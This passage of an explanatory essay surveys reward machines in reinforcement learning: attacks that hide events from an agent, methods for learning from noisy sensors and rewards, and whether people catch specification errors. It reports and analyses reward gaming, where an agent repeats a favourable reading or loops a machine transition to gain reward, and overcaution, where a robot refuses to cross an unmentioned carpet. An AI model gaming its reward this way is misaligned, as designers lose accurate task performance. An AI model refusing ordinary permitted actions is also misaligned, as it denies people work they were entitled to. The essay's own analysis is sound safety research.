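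Errors also matter after training, when the agent still relies on the machine state and someone may interfere with the events. The thesis *Adversarial Attacks to Reward Machine-based Reinforcement Learning* (Nodari, 2023) proposes what it describes as the first class of attacks on such agents. The attacker wants the agent to fail, has no access to its training, and knows little about how it works internally. In a "blinding" attack, the attacker hides events from the machine. If the coffee robot's machine never registers the coffee, it stays in u₀, and the robot never sets off for the office.

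Some versions hide chosen events, and others aim at particular transitions of the machine. The attacker can also choose the timing, for example by hiding every instance of an event or by starting at random with a probability of 30%, 40% or 50%. Nodari designed the tests around three small worlds where the agent sees only part of its surroundings:

- In Cookie World, the agent has to find and eat a cookie.
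- In Keys World, it has to open two doors, carrying one key at a time.
- In Symbol World, it reads an instruction and then has to collect the right symbol from the right room. A wrong symbol costs it 1.

Nodari trained 20 agents in each world, half of them with automated shaping, and ran every experiment for 1,000 episodes per agent. For comparison, the tests included random errors, both missed and invented events, at rates from 1% to 50%. Attacks scored higher for causing failures and lower for altering many readings, since a defender might notice. An attack that makes half of all episodes fail without visible tampering scores about the same as one that makes every episode fail by altering a fifth of the readings.

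Parac and colleagues report that sensor errors significantly degraded performance because agents skipped necessary subtasks or pursued the wrong ones. These agents had correct reward machines and had learned the tasks well, except for those trained without reward shaping in Keys World, most of which had not converged after a million steps.

### Learning a machine from unreliable events

Methods such as JIRP replace their reward machine whenever a run contradicts it. Faulty sensors produce such contradictions constantly, so a machine that fit every run would mostly encode sensor errors.

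Parać, Nodari and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Robust Reward Machines from Noisy Labels*, introduced a method called PROB-IRM that tolerates some contradictions. It works as follows:

1. Bayes' rule turns each sensor reading into a probability, such as the 65% above.
2. The algorithm samples several definite histories from these probabilities. A coffee event with a probability of 0.65 appears in about 65% of the samples.
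3. A logic-based learner looks for the machine with the lowest total cost. It pays for the length of the machine's description and for each sampled history that the machine gets wrong.
4. The agent doesn't commit to one machine state. It keeps a probability for each, and chooses its actions from those.
5. When the machine's predictions about how episodes end become too poor, the algorithm learns a new one.

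The method assumes that the agent knows for certain whether an episode ended in success or failure, which a human supervisor might tell it.

The 2024 experiments used three office tasks: coffee, coffee and mail, and visiting four locations in order. Only the sensor for the first required event was unreliable (two sensors in the coffee-and-mail task), with readings right 90%, 80% or 50% of the time. Agents with learned machines often matched agents with hand-written ones in a similar number of episodes. The exceptions were the coffee-and-mail task at 50% accuracy and the four-location task at 80% and 50%. When all the sensors in the coffee task were unreliable, Parać and colleagues found that the method worked dependably down to about 75% accuracy. At 50%, training did not finish within 24 hours.

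The 2026 version replaces the Q-tables with neural networks trained by PPO and adds three water-world tasks. Sensor readings were correct 100%, 90% or 80% of the time, and the errors were again mainly in the first sensor.

| Method | With perfect events | With unreliable events |
|---|---|---|
| PROB-IRM | Solved all six tasks | Solved all six, but less reliably for four locations at 80% |
| A learner that ignores noise | Solved five of the six | Much worse, and failed to converge for four locations |
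| PPO with a recurrent network | Solved two water-world tasks, slowly | Much the same |

Longer tasks remain a problem. With readings that were right 80% of the time, Parac and colleagues saw good results for sequences of up to three locations, a decline at four and a collapse at five. If each required event has a 0.8 probability of surviving the sampling, all of them survive in 51% of samples with three locations but only 33% with five, and false alarms elsewhere add further errors. Learning the machine also takes up a larger share of the running time. It took less than 0.01% in the coffee task, but averaged 27% for four locations at 80% accuracy and reached 75% in the worst run.

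A correct machine isn't always the best one when the sensors are poor. When every sensor in the coffee task was unreliable, PROB-IRM's agents outperformed those with the perfect hand-written machine. In the perfect machine, a single step with both "coffee" and "office" leads straight from u₀ to the end. Each step of an episode slightly raises the probability that this has happened, and once it is high enough the episode stops, although the robot has delivered nothing. In the learned machine, that probability built up more slowly.

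An agent's belief can also grow without new evidence. In another worked example, the robot steps onto a coffee tile and puts the probability that it has coffee at 0.65. It then bumps into a wall twice and stays on the tile. Each time, it counts the same reading as new evidence, so the probability rises to 0.88 and then 0.96. Parac and colleagues report that this made little practical difference in their experiments, but an agent that earns reward as its belief in success rises still has an incentive to repeat a favourable reading.

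The treatment of rare events is more worrying for safety. The learner may ignore a history if explaining it adds a larger penalty than getting it wrong, and a rare event looks much like a sensor error. In one small example, an agent can finish by visiting either A or B. Each transition in the machine adds a penalty of 6, and leaving every history unexplained adds 10. If half the runs end at A and half at B, a machine with both transitions has a penalty of 12. A machine with only the transition for A has a penalty of 11, which is 6 for the transition and 5 for the unexplained runs that end at B, so the learner selects it. The experiments used a penalty budget of 3,200 instead of 10 and gave extra weight to whichever outcomes were rare, so this particular mistake is unlikely there. But extra weight for failed episodes protects a vase only if breaking it ends the episode in failure.

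In a further test, Parac and colleagues replaced the simulated sensors with simple classifiers trained on 1,000 random episodes. They graded each classifier by its F1 score, which penalizes both misses and false alarms and is 1 for a perfect detector. The classifiers averaged 0.95 for mail and 0.94 for coffee, but only 0.59 for decorations, the only things in that office the robot has to avoid. Agents using these classifiers fell short of the best performance, even when they had the perfect machine.

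### Noisy rewards

The reward can be unreliable even when the events are reliable. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* gives the example of a miner who has to find equipment, dig up gold or platinum and take it to market, where the price varies from day to day. Each transition of a stochastic reward machine outputs a probability distribution over rewards instead of a number.

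Noise of this kind isn't misspecification, because two machines whose rewards are equal on average have the same best policy. An agent can therefore still learn the right behaviour from a reward that is right on average. Noise becomes a problem when the agent has to learn the machine itself. An algorithm that assumes exact rewards treats every change in reward as a contradiction and infers ever larger machines to explain the changes.

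The proposed algorithm assumes a known bound on the noise. It searches for the smallest machine whose average reward at each step lies within that bound of the reward the agent received, then corrects the averages as it collects more data. The experiments ran each method ten times and compared the algorithm with JIRP, which ignores noise, and with a baseline that replays each contradictory run several times and averages the results.

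| Environment | New algorithm | Replay and average | JIRP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mining | Learned an optimal policy fastest | Slower, with 20 replays per contradiction | Timed out |
| Harvest, a farming cycle | Learned an optimal policy | Got stuck collecting five samples per run | Timed out |

Without noise, all three did equally well.

The method breaks down if one transition's range of possible rewards lies within another's. Suppose one transition gives rewards between 0.1 and 0.2 and another gives rewards between 0 and 1. Their averages are 0.15 and 0.5, but every reward from either transition lies within 0.5 of the second average, so the algorithm may treat the two as the same. The method also can't correct a consistent bias. If the market's scales overweigh platinum by 10%, the average reward will be wrong too, and the learned machine will reproduce the error, as would a machine inferred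 from any faulty reward.

### Can people find the mistakes?

A common argument for reward machines is that people can read them. This would make up for many of the problems above if readers noticed when a machine left out something that matters, such as a vase the agent could break, or required steps to be done in an unnecessary order.

The best-known test of such a claim used a different notation, signal temporal logic, which describes how quantities change over time. In *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic* (2023), Siu, Leahy and Mann asked 62 people, some of whom knew formal methods, to check specifications written in this logic. Participants had to judge whether a set of constraints would keep an agent safe and let it complete its task in a game of capture the flag on a grid.

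Participants' judgements were correct 45% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. They leaned towards approval, so they did better on valid specifications than on the invalid ones a safety check is meant to catch. They were about as confident when wrong as when right, and those who knew formal methods were especially prone to overconfidence.

A five-state diagram may well be easier to read than a set of temporal formulas, so the 45% figure doesn't carry over directly. But Zhou and Li published a constraint with an apparent sign error, and Creus Castanyer and colleagues published a robot-arm machine with a loop that an agent could repeat to gain reward. Larger machines are even harder to read. Nodari's machine for Symbol World has 11 states, nine of them for the possible instructions, and the thesis prints only excerpts from it.

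Defenders of formal specifications can fairly reply that nobody has to rely on reading the machine. Besides checking guards and loops, a program can run the machine on example histories and test whether a run that breaks a decoration can still earn 1. In the edited coffee machine it can, and the program can print the offending run, which is far easier to judge than a formula. The designer can then repair the machine by restoring the decoration arrows. With a neural reward, the designer would have to collect examples of broken vases, retrain the network and hope that it had learned the intended reward.

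I find this convincing for faults in what the machine contains. It helps much less with what the machine omits, because someone has to think of vases before asking about them.

### Treating the written reward as evidence

Another approach is to assume that the designer has left something out. In *Inverse Reward Design* (2017), Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues treat the programmed reward as evidence about the true reward, rather than as the true reward itself. Designers choose a reward because it produces good behaviour in the environments they have in mind, so it provides little evidence about what they want in situations they never considered.

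The method expresses this as a probability. If r* is the true reward and r̃ the programmed one, the designer chooses r̃ with a probability

P(r̃ | r*) ∝ exp( β × true value of the behaviour that r̃ produces in the design environment )

where β measures how good the designer is at choosing rewards. Bayes' rule turns this round and gives a probability for each candidate r*. In the paper's main example, a designer writes a reward for a robot that crosses grass and dirt, and the robot later meets lava. The programmed reward can't be evidence about lava, because there was none in the design environment. A robot that plans cautiously across the remaining candidates goes around it.

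Apply this to the coffee machine without its decoration condition, and suppose the designer tried it only in an office with no decorations. Let there be three equally likely candidates for the true reward for a breakage: 1, 0 and −1. All three fit the designer's choice equally well, so the evidence doesn't favour any of them. In the new office, where the vase breaks on step 5 of the short route, the returns are:

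| Candidate reward for a breakage | Short route | Clean route |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.04 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0.39 | 0.25 |
| −1 | −0.27 | 0.25 |

The short route averages 0.39, so a robot that maximised the average would still break the vase, while one that maximised the worst case would go around it.

Symbolic constraints fit into this scheme. A sign constraint that a breakage never earns a positive reward removes the first candidate. The short route's average then falls to 0.06, and even the less cautious robot walks around the vase. Much of what this scheme needs already exists. Zhou and Li's algorithm keeps a distribution over the values of the holes but trains the agent only on the means. It could instead train the agent to do well under the worst of several draws from that distribution. This would need testing, partly because a robot that avoids everything its designer never mentioned may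 refuse to cross a new carpet.

The method Singha proposes looks for doubt in a different place, namely in disagreement between value estimates or between annotators' ratings. It ranks actions by

J = μ / (1 + λ(α σ_m + β σ_h))

where μ is the average value estimate, σ_m is the spread of the estimates and σ_h is the spread of the ratings. With the paper's settings (λ = 2, α = β = 0.5), the denominator is simply 1 + σ_m + σ_h, so an action with a value of 10 and a total spread of 1 scores 5.

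On a 10×10 grid with a goal reward of 10 and three traps that each give a deceptive reward of 4, DQN agents entered the traps about 4,290 times in the last 100 episodes, while agents with the new method entered them 274 times. But one of the three simulated annotators' ratings had a spread of 1.0 at the traps and 0.2 elsewhere, so the experiment's design already marked the traps as doubtful. It is also unclear how well the agents did the actual task. In a smaller grid, their average true return was −4.0, which is what an agent would get by taking all 40 steps without reaching the goal, with a penalty of 0.1 per step. The paper also reports a gap of 3.2 between their observed and true returns, although its own figures of 9.1 and −4.0 differ by 13.1.

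The formula also weakens penalties when annotators disagree, because dividing a negative value by a number above 1 brings it closer to zero. If breaking a vase is worth −1 and the annotators disagree about it with a spread of 1, its score rises to −0.5, so their disagreement makes breaking the vase more attractive. Singha's guarantees about the score cover only values that aren't negative. Subtracting the uncertainty would avoid the problem, since it lowers positive and negative scores alike. Singha considers a version of subtraction that stops at zero but rejects it because of its abrupt cut-off.

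With that change, the method could work on a reward machine, and annotators could rate the six arrows of the coffee machine instead of every action on every tile. If they disagreed about an arrow, the designer would know which number to reconsider. But annotators can only disagree about arrows that are already in the machine. Inverse reward design has a similar limit, because the robot can be cautious about vases only if its input distinguishes a vase from the floor.
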